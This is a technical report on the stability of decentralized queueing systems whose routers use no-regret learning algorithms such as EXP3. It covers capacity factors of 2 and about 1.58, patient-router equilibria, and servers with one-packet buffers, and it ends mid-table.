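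Sentenac and colleagues published simulations of EXP3.P.1, a close variant of EXP3, along with their code. Their harder test had four routers and four servers. Each router received a packet with probability 5/16. One server always succeeded, and each of the other three succeeded with probability 3/16. The queues grew over a million rounds with no sign of levelling off.

The incentives in this test resemble those in the two-router example. If all four routers use the fast server, each clears a quarter of a packet per round, more than the 3/16 it would get elsewhere. But 1.25 packets arrive per round and only 1 leaves. By the same growth-rate formula, fixed randomisations could have kept the system stable, for example if one router always used the fast server and each of the others sent 60% of its packets to its own slow server.

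In an easier test, EXP3.P.1 kept the queues short over 100,000 rounds. The arrival rates ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, and each server's success rate was 2.1 times the corresponding arrival rate, just above the factor of two that guarantees stability for suitable no-regret learners. The second-fastest server succeeded 73.5% of the time, so four routers crowding the fastest one would each have had a strong myopic incentive to leave.

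These experiments are better documented than the 2020 remark, but they support only part of it. Sentenac and colleagues plotted the average queue length, not the routers' choices, so the queue growth in the harder test is consistent with all four crowding the fast server but does not prove it. Because EXP3.P.1 restarts, its play is also not time-independent. In the talk with the 0.47 server, Tardos still listed it as an open possibility that more natural learning processes, perhaps even ordinary no-regret ones, do better than the worst case.

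## Can no-regret queues stay stable without reaching an equilibrium?

Queues can stay stable without reaching an equilibrium if the servers have enough spare capacity. In their first 2020 paper, Gaitonde and Tardos proved that routers with low regret keep their backlogs bounded if the servers favour older packets and are fast enough that a central coordinator could handle twice the arrivals. The proof assumes nothing about the routers' strategies except low regret, so the strategies may keep changing and never settle.

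### What a central coordinator needs

Number the n routers from the highest arrival rate to the lowest, and the servers from the fastest to the slowest. Leaving aside trivial cases with rates of exactly 1, a coordinator who knows all the rates can keep the system stable if and only if, for every k from 1 to n,

μ_1 + … + μ_k > λ_1 + … + λ_k.

The condition is necessary because k routers send at most k packets per round, so even with the k fastest servers to themselves, they cannot clear more than the left side on average. It is sufficient because the coordinator can then find a fixed lottery over one-to-one assignments of routers to servers that lets every router clear more packets than it receives. The coordinator does not need to know the backlogs.

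The two-router example from the previous section meets the condition, since 1 > 0.51 and 1.49 > 1.02.

### The factor-of-two theorem

For selfish learners, Gaitonde and Tardos require the same condition with the service rates halved and a little room to spare. There must be some η > 0 such that, for every k,

½(1 − η)(μ_1 + … + μ_k) ≥ λ_1 + … + λ_k.

Suppose time is divided into windows of w rounds, and every router has low regret with high probability on each window. Then for every r, the expected rth power of the total backlog stays below a constant at all times, which bounds the backlog's mean and variance. The theorem doesn't cover the two-router example, because doubling its arrivals gives 2.04 packets per round and the servers can clear only 1.49.

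"High probability" here means at least 1 − η/(128n) for each router and window. A router's choices may depend on its past feedback and the ages of its packets, but not on how many packets it holds. EXP3.P.1 satisfies this on any one given window.

But the proof requires the guarantee to hold on every window. A learner that has almost stopped choosing a server before a window starts may be slow to return if that server improves. Gaitonde and Tardos therefore add "freezing", a technique from Lykouris, Sridharan and Tardos that keeps the probability of every action high enough for the regret analysis to restart at any round. Sentenac and colleagues consider EXP3.P.1 suitable on windows that double in length, but the theorem as proved uses windows of one fixed length.

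Gaitonde and Tardos did not find a way to prove the theorem from a bound on expected regret alone, which is what plain EXP3 guarantees. They also note that algorithms like EXP3.P take the window length and failure probability as inputs, so the routers need mild synchronisation.

### How low regret shrinks the backlog

The proof tracks T_i, the age of router i's oldest packet. The router does not use its backlog to choose a server, so the proof can treat the next packet's arrival time as undetermined until the router clears the current one. Each cleared packet then lowers T_i by a newly drawn random amount that averages 1/λ_i.

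For any age τ, a packet counts as old if it was at least τ rounds old when the window began. Let J be the set of routers that still hold an old packet when the window ends. Because these routers held old packets throughout the window and always send their oldest packet first, every packet they cleared during the window was old.

Now take a router i in J and any server j. In about μ_j · w rounds of the window, the server would succeed with whatever packet it attempted. In each of those rounds, one of two things happened. Either some router sent the server an old packet, in which case it cleared one, or no router did, in which case i's old packet would have had priority. If the server cleared L_j old packets, router i could have cleared at least μ_j · w − L_j packets by always using it. Low regret means that the number i actually cleared, N_i, cannot be much smaller, so

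N_i + L_j ≥ μ_j · w − regret.

This form of the inequality comes from Fu, Hu and Lin (2022), in *Stability of Decentralized Queueing Networks Beyond Complete Bipartite Cases*. Suppose J contains k routers. Pair them with the k fastest servers and add up the k inequalities. If N is the total number of old packets cleared in the window, the N_i sum to at most N, and so do the L_j. Therefore

2N ≥ (μ_1 + … + μ_k) · w − total regret.

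The factor of 2 appears because the sum may count a packet twice, once for the router that sent it and once for the server that cleared it. If the theorem's condition holds and the windows are long enough to make regret negligible, N exceeds w times the combined arrival rate of the routers in J.

That is enough to outpace ageing. Multiply each router's age by its arrival rate. Over the window, the passage of time adds λ_i · w for each router in J, while each old packet cleared subtracts about λ_i · 1/λ_i = 1. The total therefore falls. Since this works for every τ, Gaitonde and Tardos add up the results over all τ, which gives the quantity

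Φ = ½ Σ_i λ_i T_i (T_i − 1).

When Φ is large, it falls on average from one window to the next. In at most η/64 of windows, a router may have high regret or the random draws may be unusually bad. These windows are too rare to cancel the decline, even if no router clears anything in them.

A quantity that falls on average whenever it is large can still have an unbounded mean. *Moment conditions for a sequence with negative drift to be uniformly bounded* (Pemantle and Rosenthal, 1998) gives an example by Madhu Sudan. At step n, the sequence equals n with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. From any positive value it falls by at least 1 on average, but its mean is n/3 because the jumps up from 0 keep getting larger.

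Their theorem excludes such cases by limiting the size of the steps. Suppose the sequence falls by at least a fixed amount on average whenever it is above some threshold, and that for some p > 2 the expected pth power of the step size stays below a constant regardless of the history. Then the rth moment of the sequence's positive part is bounded for every r below p − 1. A bound with p = 2 is not enough. The bound must cover falls as well as rises, because otherwise rare collapses could account for the entire average decline.

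Gaitonde and Tardos apply this theorem to √Φ because the steps of Φ itself grow with the ages. The steps of √Φ have bounded moments of every order, so all moments of the backlog are bounded too. The requirement that the step bound hold whatever the history is also why Gaitonde and Tardos leave future arrivals undecided. If they tracked the actual backlogs, they would have to allow for a router that holds only one extremely old packet, and clearing that packet would make the age drop by an arbitrarily large amount.

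The routers' probabilities never have to settle. They could cycle, as in Matching Pennies, or each router could use a different learning rule. Palma Foster and Tardos's later theorem for servers with buffers does not require convergence either.

The bound may be far too large to be useful. Suppose two routers each receive 0.45 packets per round and share two servers that always succeed, so η = 0.1. Even if the constant in EXP3.P.1's regret bound is 1, the windows must be about 10 million rounds long. The proof then shows a decline only once the oldest packets are more than a billion rounds old. Actual queues can be much shorter, as they were in the easier test by Sentenac and colleagues.

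### Why the factor cannot be smaller

Gaitonde and Tardos extended the two-router crowding example to n routers. Each receives (n + 1)/n² packets per round. One fast server always succeeds, and the other n − 1 slow servers each succeed with probability (n − 1)/n². If all the routers use the fast server, each clears 1/n of a packet per round, slightly more than it would clear at a slow server. But a total of 1 + 1/n packets arrive per round and only one leaves, so the backlog grows.

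When the windows grow in length, every router in this example almost surely has zero regret on all but finitely many of them, but the total backlog still grows by 1/n per round. With more routers, the system can have more spare capacity and still be unstable.

| Routers | Capacity divided by arrivals |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.96 |

Sentenac and colleagues saw the queues grow under EXP3.P.1 in the four-router system, the harder test. As n increases, the ratio approaches 2, so no factor below 2 works for every system and every no-regret learner, though a particular learner might need less.

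Fu and colleagues also show that systems with few routers need less service capacity, tightening the factor to (2k − 1)/k. Their introduction states the condition with the factor on the kth largest arrival rate alone, which cannot be right as worded, because the two-router example would then pass the test (0.51 + 1.5 · 0.51 = 1.275 < 1.49) even though it can be unstable. Applying the factor to the whole sum λ_1 + … + λ_k removes the conflict. This version follows from the argument above, because a packet that router i itself clears at server j does not make the server unavailable to i.

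For two routers, the required factor is then 1.5. The two-router example has 1.49/1.02, or about 1.46, which puts it just below the threshold.

### Why the servers must favour older packets

If servers choose at random among the packets they receive, no constant factor of spare capacity is enough to guarantee stability. Gaitonde and Tardos constructed systems with n routers that can be unstable even though a coordinator could handle arrivals larger by a factor of order n^(1/3).

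In the construction with a million routers, one busy router receives 0.02 packets per round, and the 999,999 quiet routers each receive 0.0001. The fast server succeeds with probability 0.5, and every other server succeeds with probability 0.0099. In each round, the busy router and 49 quiet ones send to the fast server, while every other router with a packet uses its own slow server.

Each of the 50 routers at the fast server has a 0.5/50 = 1% chance of clearing its packet. Those at the slow servers have a 0.99% chance, which would fall to 0.5/51, or 0.98%, if one switched to the fast server. No router can improve its chance in that round by switching, so they are in a per-round equilibrium and have low regret. But the busy router receives 0.02 packets per round and clears only about 0.01, so its backlog grows forever, although a coordinator could handle almost 25 times the arrivals.

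Age priority prevents this. The busy router's packets would soon be older than the others at the fast server, so the router would clear a packet there in half of its attempts. The quiet routers would then start to prefer the slow servers. Gaitonde and Tardos note in *Virtues of Patience* that patience does not replace this rule, but in the model of Abel and colleagues, servers with small buffers do not need it.

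### Networks with several layers

In the original model, every router can use every server. Fu and colleagues showed that the factor of 2 still suffices when each router can reach only some of the servers. The main inequality holds for any server that a given router can reach, so the proof pairs routers with servers along the available connections.

The result fails when packets have to pass through several servers in turn. Suppose each router earns 1 whenever the next server processes its packet. In one example, two routers can each use a server of their own or a shared one. Always using their own servers gives them no regret, but those servers cannot pass the packets on fast enough, so they pile up. A coordinator would send everything through the shared server and keep the system stable. Increasing all the capacities by any constant factor does not rule out such failures.

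Fu and colleagues restore the factor of 2 by changing both the payoff and the priority rule. A router with Q_i packets that successfully sends one to a server holding Q_j packets earns Q_i − Q_j, so it gains nothing by adding to a longer queue. Servers give priority to the longest queue instead of the oldest packet. The learner can still ignore the future, because the new payoff already reflects the congestion at the next step. However, this payoff has no upper limit, so EXP3's standard bounds do not cover it.

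### Penalties for late jobs

Changing the payoffs can also stabilise a single queue. *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* models a queue in which each of I players receives one new job per period. Each period has L time slots, where L is at least I, and the server completes at most one job per slot. Players choose when their jobs join the queue. Joining early means a longer wait, but a job left unfinished at the end of the period incurs a penalty and returns to its owner for the next period.

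With a penalty below 1, every player waits until the last slot. The server then completes one job per period, and the backlog grows without limit. If the penalty is always above (L + I)²L, where L is the number of slots and I is the number of players, and the players play an equilibrium in every period, the system never holds more than L + I jobs. For eight players and ten slots, a penalty above 3,240 keeps the total at 18 or below. Once there are more jobs than slots, the only equilibrium is for everyone to join at the start, so the server works through the whole period.

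The result for learners needs a penalty that grows with the backlog. Each player uses exponential weights, with a separate set for each number of jobs it might hold. If I is smaller than L and the penalty exceeds 4kL whenever the system holds k jobs, the total number of jobs almost surely stays bounded. A player with more than 2L² jobs is always better off joining at the start, and learns to do so more reliably each time it returns to the same number of jobs. The paper conjectures that a constant penalty, however large, would not be enough for these learners.

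Unlike EXP3, the algorithm takes the player's own backlog into account and uses the loss of every action instead of only the chosen one. The theorem therefore does not show that EXP3 would be stable with the same penalties.

### Cooperation instead of spare capacity

Routers that cooperate can keep their queues stable with almost no spare capacity. The ADEQUA algorithm of Sentenac and colleagues keeps the system stable whenever a central coordinator could, even though the routers don't initially know the arrival or service rates and never send each other messages.

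The routers share a source of random numbers, so they all explore in the same rounds. In some of these rounds, they use different servers to measure the service rates. In others, they pair up to measure each other's arrival rates. Both routers in a pair use the same server, and each sends a packet only if one has just arrived. If both send, the packets are equally old and the server picks one at random, so router i succeeds less often when router j gets new packets more often.

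In all other rounds, each router computes the coordinator's lottery from its own estimates and uses the shared random number to draw an assignment. If the estimates are close, the routers nearly always draw the same assignment and avoid each other. Their play approaches a correlated equilibrium of the patient game, so this system has a form of equilibrium as well as stability.

Each router needs the total number of routers, a distinct identity number and a clock synchronised with the others. The proven bound on the backlog also grows exponentially with the square of the number of servers. In simulations, ADEQUA stabilised the four-router system, but it took longer than EXP3.P.1 to learn in the easier test.

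*Efficient decentralized multi-agent learning in asymmetric bipartite queueing systems* (Freund, Lykouris and Weng, 2022) removes the need for shared random numbers and identities. Each router attaches bids to its packets based on its backlog and its estimates of the service rates, which may differ from router to router. Each server then picks the packet with the highest bid. The bound on the backlog is polynomial in the number of routers and servers. Like ADEQUA, the algorithm requires every router to follow the prescribed rule, whereas the factor-of-two theorem holds when each router pursues its own payoff with any suitable no-regret learner.

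## What would patient queues do instead?

Patient routers need less spare capacity than myopic ones. Gaitonde and Tardos proved that if every router picks the fixed randomisation that serves it best in the long run, all equilibria are stable once the servers have about 1.58 times the capacity a coordinator would need. For no-regret learners, the factor is 2. But the 1.58 result assumes the routers are already in equilibrium, and how they could learn to reach one is still an open question.

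### The patient game

In the patient game, router i commits to a probability p_ij of choosing each server j. Its cost is the long-run growth rate of its oldest packet's age. This is the limit of T_i(t)/t, where T_i(t) is that age after t rounds. In a long-run equilibrium, no router can lower its cost by changing only its own probabilities.

With one router and one server, the cost is 1 − μ/λ if packets arrive faster than the server can clear them, and 0 otherwise. With several routers, the calculation seems circular, because how many packets a router clears depends on whether its packets are older than the other routers', and that depends on how many packets every router has cleared.

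### How to calculate the growth rates

Gaitonde and Tardos break the circle by looking for a group of routers that falls behind fastest even when it has priority over everyone else. Suppose every router in a group S has a packet and the group has priority. At least one member sends to server j with probability 1 − Π(1 − p_ij), where the product runs over the members of S. The group therefore clears

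Σ_j μ_j · (1 − Π(1 − p_ij))

packets per round on average. Dividing this by the group's combined arrival rate gives its clearing ratio. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Calculate the clearing ratio of every possible group and find the lowest. If several groups tie, take the largest.
2. If the lowest ratio is at least 1, every remaining router has a growth rate of 0, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, each router in the group has a growth rate of 1 minus the ratio.
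3. Multiply each server's success rate by the probability that no router in the group sends to it. Remove the group and start again with the remaining routers.

Suppose routers A and B each receive 0.6 packets per round and router C receives 0.28. A fast server always succeeds, and a slow one succeeds half the time. A and B always use the fast server, while C splits its packets evenly between the two.

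| Group | Packets cleared per round | Packets arriving per round | Clearing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.667 |
| C alone | 0.75 | 0.28 | 2.679 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.420 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.833 |
| All three | 1.25 | 1.48 | 0.845 |

A and B have the lowest ratio, so their oldest packets age by 1 − 0.833 = 0.167 per round. They always occupy the fast server, which leaves C only the slow one. C clears 0.25 packets per round there but receives 0.28, so its ratio is 0.893 and its growth rate is 0.107. With both servers to itself, C could clear almost three times what it receives.

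The same method shows what a router would gain by changing its probabilities. If A sent 40% of its packets to the slow server, the group with the lowest ratio would be all three routers, at 1.35/1.48 = 0.912. Each router's growth rate would then improve to 0.088.

### Why the rates are predictable and continuous

The ages are random, so their long-run growth rates could have differed between runs or failed to converge. Gaitonde and Tardos proved that, with probability 1, each router's growth rate exists and equals the algorithm's result.

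The proof starts with the fastest-growing group. Over a long window, the highest age in the system almost never grows faster than the group's calculated rate, and the probability of an exception falls exponentially with the length of the window. The average age in the group, weighted by arrival rates, almost never grows more slowly than that rate. Since an average cannot exceed the maximum, both must grow at the calculated rate, and so must every age in the group. The probabilities of exceptions over all windows have a finite sum, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many exceptions. Eventually the group's packets are much older than everyone else's, so the group almost always has priority, and the same argument applies to the next group.

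The rates also change continuously with the routers' probabilities, even when a router moves from one group to another. In the example, suppose C uses the slow server with probability p. If p is above 0.467, C forms its own group and has a growth rate of 1 − 0.5p/0.28. If p is lower, C joins A and B, and all three have a growth rate of 1 − (1 + 0.5p)/1.48. At p = 0.467, both formulas give 0.167, so C's rate does not jump.

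In general, a router adds no more cleared packets when it joins a large group than when it joins a smaller group within it, because the larger group already uses more of the servers. So if two overlapping groups both have the lowest ratio, their union and their overlap have it too. A small change in the probabilities can break such a tie and split a group, but the parts still have almost the same growth rate.

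### Why an equilibrium exists

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem is a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist. Here, it applies to the rule that takes any profile of strategies and returns every router's best responses to the others. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, which is a profile that is among its own best responses. It requires each router's set of best responses to be non-empty and also convex, meaning that any blend of two best responses is a best response. It also requires that if a sequence of profiles converges, and a sequence of best responses to them converges, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the profiles.

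Continuity guarantees that a best response exists and that limits of best responses are also best responses. For convexity, Gaitonde and Tardos gradually move one router from one set of probabilities to another while keeping the others fixed. The router's growth rate is piecewise linear along this path, and once it starts to rise, it never falls again. So if the rate is lowest at both ends of the path, it is equally low everywhere in between.

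### Where 1.58 comes from

The main theorem shows that every router's growth rate is 0 in every long-run equilibrium if, for every k, the combined capacity of the k fastest servers is more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the combined arrival rate of the k busiest routers. No smaller factor works for every system.

If n routers each choose uniformly at random among n servers that always succeed, a given server receives nothing with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as n grows. Each server therefore clears only about 0.632 packets per round on average. If each router receives slightly more than that, the backlogs grow, even though a coordinator could clear one packet per router per round, about 1.58 times as many.

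No router can fix this alone. Each server is equally likely to be free of other routers' packets, so a router can't change the total number of packets cleared by preferring one server. The routers would all do better if each used a different server, which is also an equilibrium, but the theorem has to hold for the worst equilibrium.

Systems with fewer routers need a smaller capacity factor. The more detailed version of the theorem gives a factor of 1/(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n) for n routers, while Fu and colleagues proved that (2n − 1)/n is enough for no-regret learners.

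| Routers | Factor for long-run equilibria | Factor for no-regret learners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 1.99 |

The values in both columns are as low as possible. Uniform mixing shows this for the equilibria. The crowding example shows it for the learners if each router receives slightly more than 1/n packets per round and each slow server succeeds slightly less often than that.

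### Why the usual indifference condition fails

In an ordinary game, a player who randomises in equilibrium must earn the same average payoff from every action it uses, because otherwise it would shift probability towards the better actions. Proofs about equilibria often start from this condition, but it does not hold for patient routers.

Each router's choices also affect who has priority, so the routers' growth rates are not simple averages over servers. A router can belong to several groups that tie for the lowest clearing ratio, and a change that helps one group may hurt another. Tardos illustrates this with four routers and three servers that always succeed. One outer router always uses the left server, and the other always uses the right. Each of the two inner routers uses the middle server with probability 0.73 and the outer server on its own side with probability 0.27. Every group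 that contains both inner routers has the same clearing ratio, and these strategies form an equilibrium.

Suppose each router receives 0.74 packets per round, just below the 0.75 that a coordinator could handle. By the algorithm, every router has a growth rate of 0.011. The left inner router could try to improve its rate in two ways:

- **Use the middle server more.** If it moves 0.1 of its probability from the left server to the middle one, it collides more often with the other inner router. The two inner routers become the slowest group to clear, and their growth rate rises to 0.060.
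- **Use the left server more.** If it moves 0.1 in the opposite direction, it competes more with the left outer router. That router and the two inner ones become the slowest group, with a growth rate of 0.023.

Both changes make the router worse off, but by different amounts. Its growth rate has a sharp corner at the equilibrium, so the router has no single marginal payoff to equalize across the servers.

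### How the proof avoids indifference

Considering only a queue's switch to one other server gives a factor of 2. Gaitonde and Tardos reach e/(e − 1) by gradually transforming an equilibrium into a profile that is easier to analyse.

Suppose an equilibrium is unstable, and let k be the number of routers in its fastest-growing group. The target for the sum of these routers' probabilities of using a server is 1 at each of the k fastest servers and 0 at the others. The proof moves probability from servers above their target to servers below it and shows that this never increases the number of packets the group clears.

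The order of the moves matters because of the tied groups. In the four-router example, the smallest tied group is the two inner routers. The outer routers belong only to larger tied groups, so the proof moves their probability first. If such a move increased the number of packets the whole group clears, it would have helped the router in the original equilibrium, which is impossible. The proof then works inward to the smallest groups. The intermediate profiles are generally not equilibria, but the original incentives still rule out an increase in the number of packets cleared.

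Once every server has reached its target, the k fastest servers each have a total probability of 1. A server with that total is least likely to receive a packet when all k routers use it equally often, and it then receives one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which is more than 1 − 1/e. The group therefore clears more than 0.632 times the combined capacity of the k fastest servers. The transformation never increased the amount the group clears, so the group cleared at least as much in the original equilibrium. With the capacity that the theorem requires, this is more than the group receives, so the equilibrium could not have been unstable.

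This argument does not extend easily to networks where each router can reach only some of the servers. Fu and colleagues proved that a factor of 2 is enough for patient routers in that case, but they do not know whether it can be lowered.

### What the comparison with 2 means

The factor of 2 applies to anything that suitable no-regret learners might do, including the worst case, while the factor of 1.58 applies only to equilibria among routers with fixed probabilities. Gaitonde and Tardos acknowledge that their theorem "is not explicitly a learning result". The two factors therefore don't measure how well two learning algorithms perform.

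Still, loose proofs don't explain all of the difference. The two-router system with a 0.49 server has 1.46 times the capacity it needs, which is above 1.33 but below 1.5. All its long-run equilibria are therefore stable, even though two routers with no regret can let their queues grow forever. A particular no-regret learner might avoid that growth, and patient routers might never find an equilibrium.

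Some long-run equilibria also violate the no-regret condition. In an example by Fu and colleagues, two routers each receive 0.4 packets per round. One server succeeds slightly more than 40% of the time and the other almost always. If each router keeps to a different server, both have a growth rate of 0, so neither can improve. But the router at the slow server clears fewer than 0.5 packets per round. By the regret calculation, it would have cleared at least 0.55 at the fast server, which is often idle. A no-regret learner would therefore not stay in this equilibrium. Leaving it does no harm here, because the servers have about 1.75 times the capacity needed and two no-regret learners need only 1.5 times.

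The two theorems also guarantee different kinds of stability. The one for learners bounds the average backlog, while the one for patient routers guarantees only a growth rate of 0. A router that has reached that rate has no incentive to clear packets any faster. But Gaitonde and Tardos prove that a group's average backlog also stays bounded if the group's clearing ratio is above 1.

### What if routers could change their strategies?

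Fixed probabilities make the growth rates calculable, but they exclude simple strategies such as taking turns, which depends on the round number. In the two-router example, taking turns at the fast server would give both routers a growth rate of 0, so neither would have a reason to deviate.

Allowing more strategies could raise or lower the factor of 1.58. Routers would have more ways to deviate, which might eliminate some bad equilibria, but there would also be more candidate equilibria. The theorem does not show which effect would be stronger.

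### What would a patient learner have to measure?

A router cannot run the growth-rate algorithm because it has no access to the other routers' probabilities or arrival rates. It could instead try a set of probabilities for a while and measure how fast its oldest packet ages, which EXP3 does not do.

Such measurements are noisy. In the two-router example, when both routers always use the fast server, a growth rate measured over L rounds has a standard deviation of about 0.7/√L because the gaps between arrivals are random. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 0.007. If one router used the slow server 2% of the time, both growth rates would fall by only 0.01, so the benefit could easily go undetected even over 10,000 rounds.

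A longer window does not help if the priorities are still adjusting. In the example with A, B and C, the oldest packets of A and B are about 167,000 rounds old after a million rounds, while C's is about 107,000 rounds old. Suppose A now starts sending 40% of its packets to the slow server. At first, A and B have priority over C, and the age of their oldest packets stops growing. The age of C's oldest packet grows by 0.464 per round and takes about 128,000 rounds to catch up. All three ages then grow at their long-run rate of 0.088. Before then, A would measure a growth rate of about 0 and conclude that its queue was under control.

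These figures assume that the other routers keep their probabilities fixed. If they are also experimenting, a router cannot easily tell whether its own choice or someone else's changed its growth rate. The routers could take turns experimenting, but that would require coordination. When a lone router faces fixed opponents, its growth rate never falls again once it starts to rise along a straight path. This makes it easier to search for a best response, but it does not guarantee that several routers searching at once would reach an equilibrium.

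### Has anyone found such a learning rule?

Later work has not closed the gap between equilibrium and learning. Tardos first guessed that routers could use policy regret, which accounts for how a different strategy would have changed the history. Sentenac and colleagues found a counterexample in which routers have low policy regret but their queues still grow, even with almost twice the capacity needed.

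The ADEQUA algorithm approaches a correlated equilibrium of the patient game, but the routers follow a shared plan instead of each pursuing its own long-run payoff.

Palma Foster and Tardos mention a 2026 paper in which Nguyen, Berry and Modiano design stable policies that approach equilibria. That paper covers a different kind of network, where traffic can be divided, and prescribes how the agents behave. In October 2026, Palma Foster and Tardos still listed two related problems as future work: analysing patient agents when the servers have buffers, and developing learning algorithms that account for carryover effects and establishing whether they converge to equilibria or achieve efficient outcomes.

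## Where does EXP3 settle when servers have buffers?

In simulations of queueing systems whose servers can each hold one packet, EXP3 settles close to a per-round equilibrium. For a single queue, theory predicts exactly where it settles, and in a run of 100 million rounds EXP3 came within about 0.01% of the predicted payoff. No other fixed probabilities for choosing servers would give that queue a higher payoff. But in the system tested, the queue could clear about 11% more packets by using the servers in a well-timed order.

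### Servers that hold one packet

Abel and colleagues changed the queueing game by giving every server a buffer for one packet and dropping the rule that older packets go first. Each round now has three steps.

1. A packet arrives at queue i with probability λ_i, and every queue that has a packet sends one to a server.
2. A server with a full buffer rejects everything. A server with an empty buffer accepts one of the packets it receives, chosen at random, and returns the others.
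3. A server with a packet in its buffer, including one that has just arrived, clears it with probability μ_j. If it fails, it keeps the packet for the next round.

A queue earns 1 if a server accepts its packet and 0 if the server rejects it, so it gets feedback immediately, even if the server takes many rounds to clear the packet.

The state now includes the buffers. A queue can block its own packets, because the last one it sent may still occupy the server, but it can also use several slow servers at once. Suppose one queue receives 0.5 packets per round and every server succeeds with probability 1/3. Without buffers, no number of such servers would be enough, because the queue can try only one per round. With buffers, two are enough if the queue alternates between them. Each server then has two chances to clear a packet before the next one arrives, so it is free with probability 1 − (2/3)²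 = 5/9, which is above the arrival rate of 0.5.

Even a central coordinator cannot use all the capacity of servers with such small buffers. In a system with one queue and two servers that each succeed half the time, Abel and colleagues show that the queue must receive fewer than 23/24 packets per round, because both buffers are sometimes full. The exact limit is lower, at 5/6 of a packet per round, because a coordinator who sees the buffers and always picks an empty one still finds both full in one round out of six.

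### EXP3 with several queues

Abel and colleagues simulated EXP3 with an exploration rate of γ = 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. In their first test, three queues with equal arrival rates shared three servers with success rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. They varied each queue's arrival rate from 0.02 to 0.4 and ran 200 simulations of 50,000 rounds at each value. The backlog grew in proportion to T only when total arrivals exceeded about 90% of total service capacity, or about 0.36 packets per queue per round.

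They then drew 200 random systems with five queues and six servers and rescaled the arrival rates to test different loads. The backlog again started to grow at a load between 50% and 100% of capacity. Forced exploration is unlikely to explain these results, since γ was only about 0.0045.

Adding buffers also helped when nothing else about the system changed. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds, four queues with arrival rates of 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 used five servers with success rates of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The queues crowded the three fastest servers when there were no buffers, but with buffers they learned to use the slow servers too and cleared more packets. Abel and colleagues write that the three fastest servers' capacity exactly equals the arrivals, but by the rates they list, capacity is 1.6 and arrivals are 1.5, so capacity was slightly higher.

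Abel and colleagues found that in every configuration they tried, the queues' current probabilities approached a Nash equilibrium, apart from a little noise. They call this surprising, because no-regret learners aren't guaranteed to do so even when the rounds are independent. One of their examples has two queues with arrival rates of 1/4 and two servers with success rates of 2/3. It has two equilibria in which each queue keeps to its own server, and a third in which the queues randomise. A typical run ended in one of the first two. Across 200 simulations for each of several values of T, the distance between the queues' average play and the nearest equilibrium shrank roughly like 1/√T.

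This is last-iterate convergence, which EXP3 does not achieve in Matching Pennies. But Abel and colleagues do not prove this convergence or say how many configurations they tried. The two-queue example is also easy, since each queue would be stable if it had either server to itself.

### What kind of equilibrium is it?

Suppose every queue's probabilities have settled, and let v(j) be the average chance that server j would accept a given queue's packet. As argued at the start of the report, the queues can have no regret only in a per-round equilibrium, where each queue uses only the servers with the highest v(j).

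A long-run equilibrium requires more, because v(j) depends on the queue's own behaviour. If the queue uses server j more often, it will find its own earlier packets there more often, and v(j) will fall. A queue that takes this into account might prefer a different mix even when all its servers currently offer the same chance of acceptance. This is easiest to check for a queue with no rivals.

### The least a no-regret queue can earn

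EC 2026's *Main Technical Program* lists Palma Foster as a fifth author of the paper on small buffers. In a later paper, Palma Foster and Tardos worked out what any no-regret learner earns when it is the only one using the servers and always has a packet to send.

This problem is a recharging bandit. Immorlica's *Recharging Bandits* describes a model in which an action's expected payoff is an increasing, concave function of the time since the player last used it. In the queueing version, a server that the queue last tried d rounds ago accepts a packet with probability 1 − (1 − μ_j)^d. For a server with a success rate of 0.3, this probability is 0.3 after one round, 0.51 after two and 0.657 after three. The probability depends on when the queue last tried the server, not on whether that attempt succeeded, because the server has a packet in its buffer after either outcome. The queue therefore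 learns nothing from a rejection about when to return.

A server has its first chance to clear a packet in the round when it accepts it. After that, the packet stays for another (1 − μ_j)/μ_j rounds on average. This is 1/ρ_j, where

ρ_j = μ_j / (1 − μ_j)

is the odds that the server succeeds in a given round. Let r_j be the number of packets per round that server j accepts, and let r be the total over all servers. Server j is blocked in a share r_j/ρ_j of rounds and open in the rest. With the history held fixed, a queue that always used server j would have succeeded in every open round, so a queue with no regret must satisfy

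r ≥ 1 − r_j/ρ_j, or r_j ≥ ρ_j (1 − r).

Adding this up over all servers, and writing ρ for the sum of the odds, gives r ≥ ρ(1 − r), and therefore

r ≥ ρ / (1 + ρ).

Palma Foster and Tardos prove the inequality by adding up the payoffs that server j would have given between one attempt and the next. Over a gap of d rounds, the total is d − u/ρ_j, where u is the queue's expected payoff at the end of the gap. This holds for gaps of any length, so the inequality covers every no-regret learner, including those that never settle.

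### The only fixed mix without regret

Now suppose the queue sends to server j with a fixed probability p_j in every round. The server accepts p_j · v(j) packets per round, so it is blocked in a share p_j · v(j)/ρ_j of rounds. Setting v(j) equal to the remaining share gives

v(j) = ρ_j / (ρ_j + p_j).

A fixed mix without regret must use every server, because an unused server would always be open and leaving it out would create regret. All the v(j) must therefore be equal, which happens only if p_j is proportional to ρ_j. The only such mix is p_j = ρ_j/ρ, and its payoff is ρ/(1 + ρ).

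That is the lowest payoff any no-regret learner can have. A no-regret learner whose probabilities converge gets exactly this payoff, because they can only converge to this mix.

In the example with two servers that each succeed a third of the time, each server's odds are 1/2, so the odds total 1 and the payoff is 0.5. The queue receives 0.5 packets per round, and Palma Foster and Tardos show that it is stable under every no-regret learner only if its arrival rate is below the bound. The queue is stable if it alternates between the servers, which clears 0.556 packets per round, but not if it settles on an even random mix.

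### A run of 100 million rounds

Palma Foster and Tardos tested the prediction by running EXP3 for 10^8 rounds with three servers. The exploration rate was again 1/√T, here 0.0001, and the queue started by using each server equally often.

| Server's success rate | Odds | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.6495 |
| 0.3 | 0.429 | 0.2784 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.0722 |

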